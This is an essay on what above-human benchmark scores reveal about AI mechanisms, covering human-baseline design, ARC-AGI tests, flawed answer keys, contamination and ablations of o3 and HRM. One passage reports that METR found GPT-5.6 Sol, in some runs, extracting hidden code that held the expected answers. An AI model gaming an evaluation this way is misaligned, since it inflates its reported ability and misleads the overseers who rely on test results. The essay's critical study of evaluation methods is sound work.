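# What benchmark scores above human baselines show about how an AI system works

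## The inference from a score to a mechanism

AI systems now score above people on many tests, including tests of mathematics, programming and abstract puzzles. Reports of these results often also claim that the system must have a new architecture, or that it computes in a way no earlier system did. These claims are inferences, because a score records the system's answers and not how it produced them.

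A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and researchers use it to compare systems. The human baseline is the score a stated group of people reached on the same tasks under stated conditions. That group might be specialists, students or paid online volunteers, so a score above the baseline need not exceed the best person's score. Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022) argue in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* that rigorously comparing people and algorithms on the same task helps support accurate claims about how well an algorithm does.

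Most of these systems contain a trained network, which consists of layers of simple numerical units joined by connections of adjustable strength. Training runs examples through the network and gradually adjusts those strengths, called weights, until the outputs are close to the desired ones. Engineers write the layers and the training routine, but the procedure that the finished network follows comes out of training, which is why its mechanism is an open question.

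The transformer is the network design behind most large language models. It processes text as short pieces called tokens, and an operation called attention lets each position in the text use information from other positions. The model then assigns a probability to every possible next token and writes one token at a time. A chain of thought is intermediate text the model writes before its answer. Each step becomes part of the input for the next, so the model can work through a problem in more steps than a single pass through its layers allows.

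Other software usually surrounds the model. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls this software the harness and defines an agentic language model as a model plus its harness. The harness builds the prompts, calls outside tools, keeps track of state between requests and loops until the task is done. A published score may therefore reflect the model and harness together.

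### Four meanings of "how it works"

Someone who asks how such a system works may be asking about its architecture, its training method, its learned algorithm or its representations. The architecture is the structure of layers, connections and loops that engineers fix before training. The training method includes the data, the goal that training rewards, and the rule for changing the weights. The learned algorithm is the sequence of steps the trained network runs through between question and answer. A representation is a pattern of internal activity that carries information the system uses. The learned algorithm and the representations it works on belong to the mechanism, which is the set of parts and steps inside a trained system that causally produce its answers.

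A model with a familiar design can develop a surprising internal representation, as in a case that van Duijn and colleagues retell. Researchers trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, only to predict the next item in a sequence, in this case legal moves in records of the board game Othello. They never gave it the rules or showed it a board. Yet a probe, which is a small classifier trained to read a given piece of information from a network's internal activity, could recover the state of the whole board. When the researchers edited this internal board, the model predicted moves that were legal on the edited board. A second team found that the network coded the squares most simply as "mine" and "yours", although one might have expected "black" and "white". It would have been wrong to infer a new architecture from the model's success, and its accuracy at predicting moves would not have revealed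 this coding, which researchers found by measuring and editing the network's internal activity.

Marr's (1982) three levels for explaining a device that processes information help to place the score itself. He illustrated them in *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the first chapter of a book on vision, with a supermarket cash register. The top level is what the device computes and why. The register adds because shoppers expect four things that together define addition: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods does not matter, paying for the goods in two piles does not change the total, and a refund cancels a purchase. The middle level is the representation and algorithm, such as decimal digits added from the right with a carry whenever a column exceeds nine. The bottom level is the physical realization, in wheels or transistors.

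The way a device represents numbers affects which tasks are easy. Thirty-seven is 37 in decimal, 100101 in binary and XXXVII in Roman numerals. Decimal makes it easy to see whether a number is a power of ten but hard to see whether it is a power of two. Binary does the opposite, and Roman numerals make multiplication difficult. But all three describe the same number, and a device can add correctly using any of them.

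Marr held that the levels constrain each other only loosely, with a wide choice at each. A benchmark score belongs to the top level because it measures how well a system achieves a given mapping from questions to answers, on a sample of questions. The learned algorithm and the representation belong to the middle level. Architecture fits the scheme less neatly, since the same network can run on different chips, and the training method has no place in it because it is a fact about the system's history. Marr also complained that early AI researchers mistook a program that carried out a task for a theory of that task, and so confused what the program did with how it did it. Inferring a mechanism from a score repeats this mistake and is less excusable, because the early researchers could at least read their programs.

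### The argument, written out

Set out in full, the inference has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The system scores above people on a benchmark.
2. The score comes from the ability that the test names, and the model itself exercises that ability.
3. No familiar mechanism could have produced the score.
4. So the model contains a new mechanism.

The argument is logically valid. If something inside the model produced the score and nothing familiar could have, then something unfamiliar did. But people who use the argument tend to go straight from (1) to (4). This is most tempting when scores rise sharply, as when a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 reached 87.5% on the ARC puzzles, a result Melanie Mitchell discusses in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*.

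Testing experts would start with premise (2). *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) borrows a standard from clinical neuropsychology, under which a score counts as evidence of the named ability only after each other way of producing it has been ruled out by a separate indicator. A low score on a memory test, for instance, can reflect the impairment the test is for, but also poor concentration, refusal to engage, or deliberate underperformance. Clinicians look for separate signs of these. On a recognition test with two options, a score far below chance suggests deliberate underperformance, because it is hard to reach without knowing the answers. A high machine score has different alternative explanations. Mitchell lists, among others, test questions that were already in the training data, answers interpolated from similar questions, and accidental regularities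 in the test that give away the right answer. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) makes the same point about accuracy figures, which do not distinguish calibrated understanding from brittle pattern matching or memorized form.

A less obvious weakness is in how the steps connect. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, treats a benchmark claim as a chain of inferences and argues that good support for each link does not guarantee good support for the chain. The conclusion of one link has to be about the same object, under the same conditions, as the premise of the next, and using the same noun for both can hide a mismatch. Here, "system" in (1) may mean a model with tools, memory and several attempts, while (4) is about the model alone. The second half of premise (2) is needed to connect the two. Without it, even if premise (3) is true, it could be evidence of something new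 in the harness.

Inferring a system's performance from how it was built is no more reliable. Reynolds cites vendors of legal-research software who advertised that the way they had built their tools prevented hallucination (confident invention). A preregistered evaluation later measured hallucination on more than 17% of queries.

The word "new" in (4) can mean that people do not solve the task that way, that earlier AI systems did not use the mechanism, or that it is unknown to science, so no textbook or paper describes it. These senses are largely independent. A network might learn a method that mathematicians have known for a century but no AI system has used before. And since researchers have worked out the mechanisms of very few trained networks, a mechanism unknown to science might already exist in older models, including models with poor scores.

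### A calculator and a chess machine

A pocket calculator is faster and more reliable at arithmetic than any person, so premise (1) holds for any human baseline. Premise (2) also holds, since the test is arithmetic and the device does the arithmetic. Premise (3) is false, because engineers designed the circuits and can explain each of them. The calculator may even work the way people do. Marr notes that pocket calculators, unlike general-purpose computers, mostly compute directly in decimal, and that a child who adds from right to left and carries a digit may be using the same algorithm as the cash register. If so, the calculator's whole advantage over people comes from hardware that runs this algorithm quickly and without mistakes, and (4) is false at the level of the algorithm in every sense of "new".

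In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov by 3.5 games to 2.5, becoming the first computer to win a match against a reigning world chess champion. It chose moves by searching through its legal moves, the opponent's replies, its own answers to those, and so on for many moves ahead. An evaluation function, which its designers had built by hand from chess knowledge, scored the position at the end of each line. The machine then worked backwards, taking the best option for each side at every step, and played the move with the best guaranteed result. With 480 special-purpose chips, it examined about 200 million positions a second. Deep Thought, a forerunner that in 1988 became the first machine to beat a grandmaster in tournament play, examined at most about 700,000. Much of the improvement from beating a grandmaster to beating the champion thus came from searching nearly 300 times faster, along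 with work on the evaluation function.

Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second. No person plays chess that way, so its mechanism was new in the sense of being unlike a human's. Compared with earlier chess machines, it was mainly a much faster version of the same thing, with new chips, and scientists understood how it worked. Someone who concluded in 1997 that a machine able to beat Kasparov must contain some unknown form of thought would have been right about premise (1) but wrong about premise (3).

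The two machines refute the general rule that a beyond-human score implies a new mechanism. A defender of the inference can fairly object that people wrote those machines' procedures, whereas nobody wrote the procedure inside a trained network, so its mechanism could be unfamiliar. But not knowing which mechanism produced a particular network's score is poor evidence that no familiar one could have. Nobody wrote the procedure inside a network that scores below people either, so the high score adds little to the objection.

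Premise (3) is also hard to support from answers alone because, as *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) stresses, very different systems can give the same answers, even a table that merely stores them. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the ARC puzzles, accepts scores as evidence of understanding only alongside information about mechanism, such as what changes in the system during the test. It adds that a method that succeeds only through massive computation at test time may approximate intelligent behaviour without revealing a compact mechanism. Deep Blue would fit that description fairly well.

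### Competence and performance

Cognitive scientists distinguish between what a system does and what it is able to do, a distinction the linguist Noam Chomsky introduced in the 1960s. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) defines competence as a system's underlying knowledge, the internal rules and states that ultimately explain a capacity, and performance as how the system behaves when prompted to use that knowledge. A native speaker who says "swimmed" by accident still knows how to conjugate the verb. The same speaker may get lost in a sentence with three nested clauses because of limited memory rather than missing grammar.

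Two systems can perform alike for different reasons, which is a familiar complaint about accuracy benchmarks. They can also perform differently while sharing much of the same competence, and Firestone thinks that researchers who compare people with machines have neglected this. For example, some image classifiers confidently label a meaningless pattern "crossword puzzle", which no person would do unprompted. But the classifier has to choose from a fixed list of labels. When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from such labels too, people agreed with the machine more often than chance would predict. Other differences remain even when the comparison is fair. Nine image networks stayed at or near chance at judging whether two shapes were the same, a task that is trivial for people, and Firestone could find no difference in testing conditions that explained the gap.

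Mitchell's group gave people and three reasoning models simplified ARC puzzles and asked for the rule as well as the answer. When the models answered text versions correctly, they stated the intended rule about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people, so accuracy alone overstated the ability being tested. With images as input, the models sometimes stated the right rule but drew the wrong grid, in some cases because they had misjudged its dimensions, so accuracy understated the ability. Mitchell grants that a stated rule is only a rough guide to the process behind an answer, though the rules nearly always matched the grids the models produced.

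A claim that a system's mechanism is unlike the human one can also go wrong by misjudging how people perform the task. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns of "anthropofabulation", the habit of scoring nonhuman performance against an inflated idea of human competence. A critic who assumes that people solve a test purely by abstract reasoning, when they also rely on guesses and surface cues, will overestimate how much the machine differs from them.

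Marr and Firestone also understand competence a little differently, which affects how much premise (2) can contribute. Marr reads Chomsky's grammar as a theory of what a speaker computes that leaves open how they compute it. On that reading, we could be certain that a system has the ability a benchmark is said to measure and still know nothing about the algorithm or representation behind it. Firestone counts the internal rules and states as part of competence. Showing competence in his sense requires learning something about the system's internals, so a score alone would not be enough to establish even premise (2).

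## What a score above the human baseline measures

Whether premise (1) is true, that the system scores above people on a benchmark, can depend on the design of the study that produced the human score. Checking the premise therefore takes more than comparing the two scores.

### How researchers make a human baseline

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI systems on chemistry and biology, lists what a report should state about a human baseline: how many people took the test, their qualifications, how the researchers recruited them, the testing conditions and the resources they could use. Developers should also justify their choice of statistic for the human score if it is neither a mean nor the same statistic they report for the model.

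Whether a system scores above the human baseline can depend on which statistic is used as the baseline. Suppose five people score 40, 50, 60, 70 and 95 on a test. Their mean is 63, their median is 60 and their highest score is 95. A system that scores 65 is above the mean and the median, but two of the five people beat it. If every question was answered correctly by at least one of the five, a researcher could also report that "humans" can solve 100% of the test, although no single person did.

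The people used as the human baseline vary just as much. *VISTA* (2026), a paper on a harness for visual tasks, compares its system with people on three benchmarks. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games, the people were 486 members of the public. On AI GameStore, another set of games, they were 106 online workers, whose median score the paper sets to 100. On BabyVision, which includes mazes and tangled lines, they were 16 adults with at least a bachelor's degree, who answered 92.3% of those two kinds of question correctly. Outplaying a typical person at a new game is a different achievement from beating a small group of graduates at mazes, and a system above all three baselines would have done both.

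Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, drew up a checklist for human baseline studies and used it to review 115 baselines. They conclude that existing methods are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to support the common claims of "super-human" performance. The claims may still be true, because a margin as large as the pocket calculator's would remain even if the baseline were poorly measured. The baseline's design matters when the margin is small, or when the human score depends heavily on how researchers calculate it, as it does on the ARC tests.

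### Two human scores on ARC-AGI-2

Each task in ARC-AGI-2 shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. In *ARC-AGI-2*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) report testing candidate tasks on 407 people from varied professions. They worked alone at computers in a conference room for 90 minutes, earning $115 to $150 plus $5 for each task they solved. They succeeded in 62% of 13,405 attempts. A task could enter the benchmark only if at least two people had solved at least part of it within two tries.

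ARC Prize (2025), the foundation that runs the tests, published two human scores when it launched the benchmark. The average test-taker scored 60%, and a "human panel" scored 100%, meaning that at least two people had solved each task. The panel's score resulted from how the tasks were selected, since the designers had removed those that fewer than two people solved.

The older ARC-AGI-1 also has two human scores, 98% and an average of 64.2%. The pre-release o3's 87.5% lies between them, so whether premise (1) is true of that result depends on which human score is used. The comparison with the average slightly favors the people, who took a public set of tasks that is generally easier than the hidden set o3 took. *H-ARC* (2024), the online study behind the 64.2% average, also gives a human score of 98.8% if a task counts as solved when at least one of the roughly ten people who tried it succeeded.

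A forum post, *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, argues that comparing the panel's 100% with the scores of individual AI systems is misleading, because probably no single person has solved all 120 tasks in the set on which those systems compete. The post estimates from the published charts that about 4.8 of the nine or ten people who tried each of these tasks solved it, which makes average human performance 53% or lower. It also explains why this average may understate what people can do. Participants had a fixed 90 minutes and earned $5 per solution, so they could earn the most by skipping hard tasks. Some tasks may also have more than one defensible answer.

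The panel score still shows that some ordinary people can solve each task, so a system's failure can't be explained by the question being impossible. It is a poor baseline for claiming that a system does better or worse than people. The average is better for that purpose, though it measures how paid volunteers perform when they are in a hurry.

The designers also removed the tasks that brute-force search programs had solved in an earlier contest. Keeping tasks that people can solve and dropping those that machines have solved suits a test meant to be easy for people and hard for AI. But it widens the gap between human and machine scores before any new system takes the test, so a low machine score on such a benchmark partly reflects how its designers picked the tasks.

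### The median finisher on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to discover the controls, the rules and the goal, and the score depends on how few actions the player needs. The ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes human tests at a centre in San Francisco, which paid participants much as in the earlier tests. About ten people tried each game, each of them only once. The organisers asked them to stop after 20 minutes and cut them off after 30. They excluded a few people who raced through the games without much effort. A game qualified if at least two people finished all its levels.

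For each level, the testers then set the baseline at the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it. If the baseline is *h* actions and a system takes *a* actions, the system's score for the level is (*h*/*a*)², up to a cap. Because the ratio is squared, a system that takes ten times as many actions as the baseline scores 1% rather than 10%. A system that does not complete the level scores zero.

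Suppose ten people try a level and five complete it, in 12, 15, 20, 30 and 60 actions. The baseline is 20. A system that takes 25 actions scores (20/25)², or 64%, even though it did better than seven of the ten people, including the five who never completed the level. The baseline excludes people who fail, so a score of 100% matches a typical successful player, not a typical player.

The difference is large in practice. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts by people at the 25 public games. They solved the whole game in 145 of those attempts (42%). All ten people who tried one game solved it, while only 2 of 14 solved another. ARC Prize's claim that people can solve 100% of the games is correct in the same sense as the panel score on ARC-AGI-2.

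In *momom2's shortform*, momom2 calls this "basically p-hacking" because the metric puts humans at 100% by definition and then hides any performance above that. The metric does put humans at 100%, though ARC Prize publishes its rule and anyone can recompute the scores. The total score also hides performance above the human baseline, since it cannot exceed 100%, but the action counts do not. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra's best score was 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another, and that in the second it used fewer actions than the median finisher on 96% of levels. That result is beyond human in a precise but rather narrow sense, because it counts only moves in the game. Astra could reason between moves without penalty, whereas the people had to watch their time.

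The foundation also says that people and models received the same information about the games. But the human players had no code interpreter or scratch pad, while even the simpler of Astra's two harnesses let it carry notes from turn to turn.

Benchmark designers choose the human baseline and can revise it. The baseline was originally the second-best player on each level. In April 2026 ARC Prize moved it to the median, because on at least one level an unlucky early choice could put the second-best player's count out of reach. The change raised scores by only about half a percentage point, but beating the baseline now means doing better than the median player rather than the second-best.

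### "Superhuman" language scores

Language researchers had run into these problems some years earlier. SuperGLUE is a collection of ten tests of language understanding, and by 2023 the best systems were above the human baseline on six of them. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, checked where the human scores came from and found that on almost all the tests, the systems had answered every question but people had answered only a sample, often of just 100. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, this sample was about 3% of the test. People scored 89.0% and the best of the leading systems scored 92.4%. Chance alone moves a score like the human one up or down by about three points on a sample of 100, so most of the 3.4-point margin could be luck.

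Pay ranged from $3.60 to $23.75 an hour, and nobody had recorded it for one test. Declerck and colleagues suspect that low pay explains part of the gap on the test that paid least, which is plausible but a guess.

The tests also differed in how they combined people's answers. One averaged individual scores, while most of the others took a majority vote, usually among five people. A majority vote tends to be more accurate than the individual voters. If three people each get 80% of yes-or-no questions right and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 90% of the time. Using a majority vote therefore made the human baseline harder for a system to pass. Since some flaws in these baselines favour people, a better study would not necessarily show people outscoring the system.

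### When the answer key is wrong

According to one passage in SuperGLUE, shower gel is a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo. The question is whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel, and the answer in the key is yes, so a person who reads the passage carefully loses a mark.

If the answer key to a 100-question test contains six errors, a person who answers every question correctly scores 94. A system that reproduces all six errors but gets two of the other 94 questions wrong scores 98, so it appears superhuman even though the person knew more. Each point above 94 requires matching another of the key's errors. A system can learn to match them if it has seen the key. It can also pick up the habits of the people who wrote the key if they labelled its training examples.

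OpenAI found similar faults in 2026, when it audited two programming tests. In both, a model has to change a real piece of software, for instance to fix a bug, and automatic checks serve as the answer key by testing whether the change works. Notes from the Circus' *The Automated Understudy*, an essay that quotes the audits, reports that OpenAI found serious problems with the checks or the task description in 59.4% of the tasks it examined from SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI examined only part of the set, so this is not an error rate for the whole benchmark. It also found that all the leading models it tested could reproduce the original human fix, or exact details of the problem statement, for certain tasks. Gemini 3 Flash could recite details of a problem and its answer from the task's identification number alone.

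The two faults make each other worse. A check that wrongly rejects a correct repair will usually still accept the original one, because whoever wrote the check had that repair to work from. A model that has memorized the original can therefore pass, while a good programmer who writes a different but correct repair fails.

In February OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. It withdrew that recommendation in July after finding that roughly 30% of Pro's tasks were also broken. Over the preceding eight months, the best models' scores on Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3%. The total score alone does not show whether the models had memorized anything. If every broken task rejected correct solutions, a model could not get much above 70% without memorizing answers, and the last ten points would be suspicious. But a task can also be broken because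 its checks accept incorrect solutions.

### Whether the test measures the ability in its name

A test with a correct answer key and a carefully measured human baseline can still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is named for. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers have to infer traits such as extraversion from answers to questionnaires. Melanie Mitchell, in *"AI now beats humans at basic tasks": Really?* (2024), calls benchmark names like "reading comprehension" wishful mnemonics, because they describe what the makers hope their questions test.

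The first half of premise (2), that the score comes from the ability the test is supposed to measure, is a claim of construct validity. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, shows one reason this is hard to establish. Psychologists look at how scores on many tests rise and fall together across people, and infer a few underlying abilities that would explain the pattern. When Kearns applied this method to language models' scores on a public leaderboard, one factor dominated, and it seemed to represent model size. Larger models do better on most tests, so scores on tests of supposedly different abilities can rise together without any shared ability behind them. Kearns then built a statistical model in which size affects abilities and abilities affect scores, allowing for measurement error. This model fitted the data better than the psychologists'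 method, and it predicted scores on benchmarks left out of the fit more accurately than a rival method from computer science.

Kearns also suggests that combining many imperfect benchmarks can give a better estimate of an ability. This works if the benchmarks' errors tend to cancel, but some errors push in the same direction. A review of 445 benchmark studies found major methodological problems in nearly all of them, according to the news site The Decoder.

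#### Contamination

Contamination is an error that usually raises scores. It occurs when a model's training data contains test questions or close copies of them. The people who set a human baseline normally haven't seen the questions before, while a contaminated model may have seen the answers. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) looked for contamination in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, by searching the web for nine questions from each subject. For 13.8% of the questions, they found the correct answer and a good part of the wording online.

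A question can be online without having been in the training data, so the paper also tested six models directly by hiding one of a question's wrong options and asking the model to write it. On average, the models reproduced the hidden option word for word 14% of the time. Some wrong options are easy to guess, since a question offering 2, 4 and 8 may well include 16. Long phrases are much harder to guess, so the result is fair evidence that some of the models had seen some of the questions.

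The paper's other results are weaker. When 100 questions were reworded to describe the key people and things indirectly, average accuracy fell by seven points, which the paper interprets as a sign that the models had memorized the wording. But GPT-4o wrote the new versions and was the only one of the six models whose accuracy did not fall, so the new versions may simply have been harder for the other models. DeepSeek-R1, a capable reasoning model, scored 29% on the original questions, hardly better than guessing among four options, which suggests that something went wrong in the experiment. The paper also estimates that contamination adds about four points to MMLU scores, but it did not measure this effect. It multiplied the reported accuracy by the contamination rate and by a fixed factor of 0.4.

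#### Shortcuts

A model can also use a shortcut to correctly answer a question it has never seen. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer on the test without requiring the ability being tested. Mitchell retells the case of a system that was good at recognizing malignant skin cancers in photographs. One of its important cues was a ruler in the picture, because photographs of harmless growths were less likely to include one. Another system did well on a test of logical inference between sentences by learning that certain keywords tended to go with certain answers, a pattern that was as unintended as the rulers.

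People could also use such clues if they noticed them, but a person in a baseline study sees a few dozen questions, while a model may train on many thousands of examples with the same flaw. A shortcut is therefore likely to raise the model's score without changing the human baseline.

Models that can run code can take a cruder shortcut by reading the answer from the testing software. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person and reports the length of task that a model completes half the time. Notes from the Circus recounts that METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and found that in some runs the model had extracted hidden code detailing the expected answer. Counting those runs as failures gave a task length of about 11 hours, leaving them out gave about 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270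 hours. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. The evaluators caught the shortcut because they had records of what the model did. A benchmark that kept only the final answers would have given the largest figure, with no sign that the model had used a shortcut.

### Claude Opus 5 on two puzzle tests

In July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, where the previous record was 7.8%. ARC Prize attributed the gain to stronger logical reasoning. As evidence it cited behavior it had not seen from a model before, such as translating a game into algebraic notation and working out equations for reflections unprompted. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reported a less striking result on Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games built by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 scored 43.4, statistically level with Kimi K3 and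 Anthropic's own Fable 5. Its improvement over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was far smaller than on ARC-AGI-3.

The ARC-AGI-3 result was well below the human baseline, but the contrast is directly relevant to premise (2). If the gain came from a general ability to work out unfamiliar games, a similar gain should appear on other unfamiliar games.

Ning attributes Opus 5's gain to training on material of the same genre. Anthropic developed the model after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, so it could have prepared the model with similar puzzles without using the actual tasks. Anthropic has not explained the gain, and Witness cannot show what data Anthropic used. Ning's evidence comes mainly from two games. In one, which used common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making its first move. In the other, which combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8.

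Greg Kamradt, one of the researchers behind ARC-AGI-3, replied that neither game is strong evidence. A game with common mechanics may not test novelty, and a poor result on one odd game could be an isolated failure. Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games, though it scored far lower overall. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 did show broader gains on Witness, but much smaller ones. He expects gains on other kinds of abstract puzzles as developers add more unusual cases to the training, as happened with programming tests.

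Part of the contrast may come from the scoring formula. Because ARC-AGI-3 squares efficiency, a system that halves its actions on the levels it already completes can quadruple its score on them. A rise from 7.8% to 30.2% therefore does not necessarily mean that the model became four times better at anything, and it can be consistent with a smaller rise on a test that uses another formula. The formula cannot be the only reason, since Opus 5 also solved five games that no model had solved before.

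Genre training and better reasoning could both have contributed, and practice on many puzzle games might well improve exploration in general. As Kamradt said, separating their effects would take detailed results from many more unfamiliar tasks. For now, the smaller gain is the safer estimate of how much Opus 5 improved at unfamiliar games in general, and the larger one shows how much it improved at games in the style of ARC-AGI-3. If Ning is right, the difference between the two gains came from the training data and would not require a new architecture.

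### What private and freshly written tests can rule out

Benchmark designers can rule out contamination in the strict sense by keeping their questions secret, or by writing new ones for each round of testing. A model cannot have memorized a question or an answer that was never in its training data. The official ARC-AGI-3 scores, for example, come from 110 private games, and the foundation has published another 25. As long as the private games stay secret, the model plays each one for the first time, as the human players did.

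Keeping a test's tasks hidden protects it less the more the test is used. Chollet and colleagues point out that the ARC-AGI-1 contests used the same 100 hidden tasks from 2020 to 2024 and gave contestants an estimated 10,000 scores. Each score reveals very little about the tasks, but a team that keeps changes that raise its score and drops those that lower it gradually adapts its system to those 100 tasks without ever seeing them.

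Keeping the test tasks secret also doesn't stop developers from training on similar ones. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how this works. A developer asks a model to invent tasks in the style of the public ones, has it solve them, checks the solutions automatically, trains the model on the reasoning that succeeded, and repeats. Millions of such tasks can cover the possibilities so densely that a hidden task resembles one the model has already practised. The foundation believes that this happened with the first two ARC benchmarks, by accident or on purpose. It cites a run in which Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to the number 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which are the right colours for ARC puzzles, although the prompt hadn't mentioned ARC or any colours. This shows that the model knew ARC material well, but not how much that knowledge contributed to its score, since ARC has published many tasks and a model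 could learn the colour code from those alone.

ARC-AGI-3 addressed this by making the private games unlike the public ones and unlike each other. The designers considered two games probably too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate solutions combined. This controls the overlap among the foundation's own games, but not their overlap with anything a developer might generate.

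Wrong answer keys, shortcuts and badly chosen baselines are harder to find in a test that outsiders haven't seen. Declerck and colleagues caught the problem with the shower-gel question because they could read it.

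## Which part of a system produced the score

A score depends on the model, but also on how many attempts the system gets, what its developers trained it on, and which harness it runs in. The second half of premise (2) assumes that the score comes from the model itself. Researchers separate the influences on a score by ablation, which means removing or replacing one component to see how much of the result depends on it. How much they can remove depends on their access. Outsiders could change almost nothing about OpenAI's o3, while with GPT-6 Astra they could change the harness and a few settings. They could remove or replace any part of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model because its code is public.

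### o3 and "architecture is everything"

In December 2024 a pre-release version of o3 scored 75.7% on 100 hidden ARC-AGI-1 tasks when it was run 6 times per task, and 87.5% when it was run 1,024 times. GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, had reached 5%. François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, wrote in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) that o3's improvement "proves that architecture is everything". He argued that giving GPT-4 more computing power could not have produced these results.

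In Chollet's view, an ordinary language model stores a huge number of small procedures and fetches the one that best matches the prompt, so it fails when a task needs a new procedure. He suggested that o3 searches through many possible chains of thought, which work like programs written in plain language, and that a second model probably rates them. He compared this to AlphaZero, a DeepMind system that plays board games by searching a tree of possible moves. He called the details speculation, but by the end of the article he stated as fact that o3 works by a form of program search.

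According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 model shows major gains through reinforcement learning scaling*, OpenAI researcher Nat McAleese described o3 more modestly, saying that it and its predecessor o1 were still "just" large language models that OpenAI had trained further with reinforcement learning. In this training, a model attempts problems and is rewarded when it succeeds. The method works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. McAleese attributed o3's advantage over o1 to more of this training.

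The two descriptions conflict less than they seem to. McAleese described the type of model and how OpenAI trained it, while Chollet mostly described what the system does when it answers. Reinforcement learning could teach an ordinary language model to test a rule on the examples and try another if it fails, all within a single chain of thought. That process could reasonably count as a search over programs.

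DeepSeek, a Chinese company, published a method of this kind in January 2025 with its model R1. The company rewarded a transformer language model for correct final answers, and the model's chains of thought grew longer and began to include checks and changes of approach. DeepSeek also reported trying tree search and failing to make it work well at scale. R1 shows that a language model can learn to reason at length without tree search, but o3 may work differently, and R1 scored far below o3 on the ARC puzzles.

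People still disagree about whether o3 uses a search tree and a separate model to rate the branches. A commenter on the forum post *o3* first argued that o3 must build a tree, because a single chain of thought could not use up thousands of dollars of computing. The commenter later passed on a rumour that o3 had generated roughly a thousand separate chains of thought for each task and submitted the most common answer.

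ARC Prize's token counts are compatible with the rumour. On the hidden tasks, o3 used about 56,000 tokens per sample in both configurations. On a second set of 400 public tasks, the average sample was shorter in the larger configuration. The larger configuration therefore cost more because it used more samples, not longer ones, though o3 could still have searched within each sample.

Voting can help a model, as it helps a panel of people, even when most of the model's samples are wrong. Suppose a model gives the right answer in 30% of its samples and its most common wrong answer in 20%. The right answer will often tie or lose in a vote among six samples, but it will almost certainly win among 1,024.

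The comparison between 6 and 1,024 samples is the closest the o3 results come to an ablation. Both runs used the same model, so about 12 points came from the additional samples and however the system combined them. Chollet's comparison between GPT-4o and o3 involves several changes at once. OpenAI had added reinforcement learning and long chains of thought and had trained the tested version on 75% of ARC's public training tasks, and ARC Prize's test allowed many samples. ARC Prize had not tested a version without the training on ARC tasks. Any of these changes could have contributed to the higher score, and none requires a new network design.

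Chollet's article also contains evidence against premise (3). A large number of low-cost contest entries, combined, could score 81% on another hidden set of ARC-AGI-1 tasks. If that set is about as hard as the one o3 was tested on, a system could score in o3's range without o3's internal mechanisms.

OpenAI has not disclosed o3's internals, and it confirmed in April 2025 that the o3 it released was not the version ARC Prize had tested. McAleese worked at OpenAI, so his statement is better evidence about the training than an inference from the score, but it is brief and nobody outside the company can check it. The safest conclusion is that OpenAI changed something important about how it trained and ran its models. Chollet was probably right that just enlarging GPT-4 would not have been enough, but that doesn't show that the architecture was responsible for the score.

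### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

In June 2025, Sapient, a research lab in Singapore, reported that its Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) scored 41% on the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks. This is below the human average of 64.2%, so premise (1) is false for HRM. But Sapient credited the score to an architecture inspired by the brain and had published its code, so other researchers could test that explanation.

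HRM has two modules, a slow one called H and a fast one called L. L updates its state several times, then H updates its state once using L's result, and the cycle repeats. The model turns H's final state into an answer. An outer loop can send the states through the process again to refine the answer, until a learned signal stops it. The developers presented H as the part that plans and L as the part that works out details.

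ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports that HRM scored 32% on the foundation's hidden ARC-AGI-1 tasks and 2% on ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize considered 32% impressive for a network with only 27 million weights. A model that had merely adapted to the public tasks might have fallen to 10% or less.

ARC Prize then replaced the two modules with an ordinary transformer with the same number of weights, and kept the rest of the training and testing procedure. The transformer came within about 5 points of HRM, although nobody had tuned its settings. When the outer loop ran only once, the two did equally well. HRM also used more computation than the transformer, so the remaining gap may not have come from the hierarchy.

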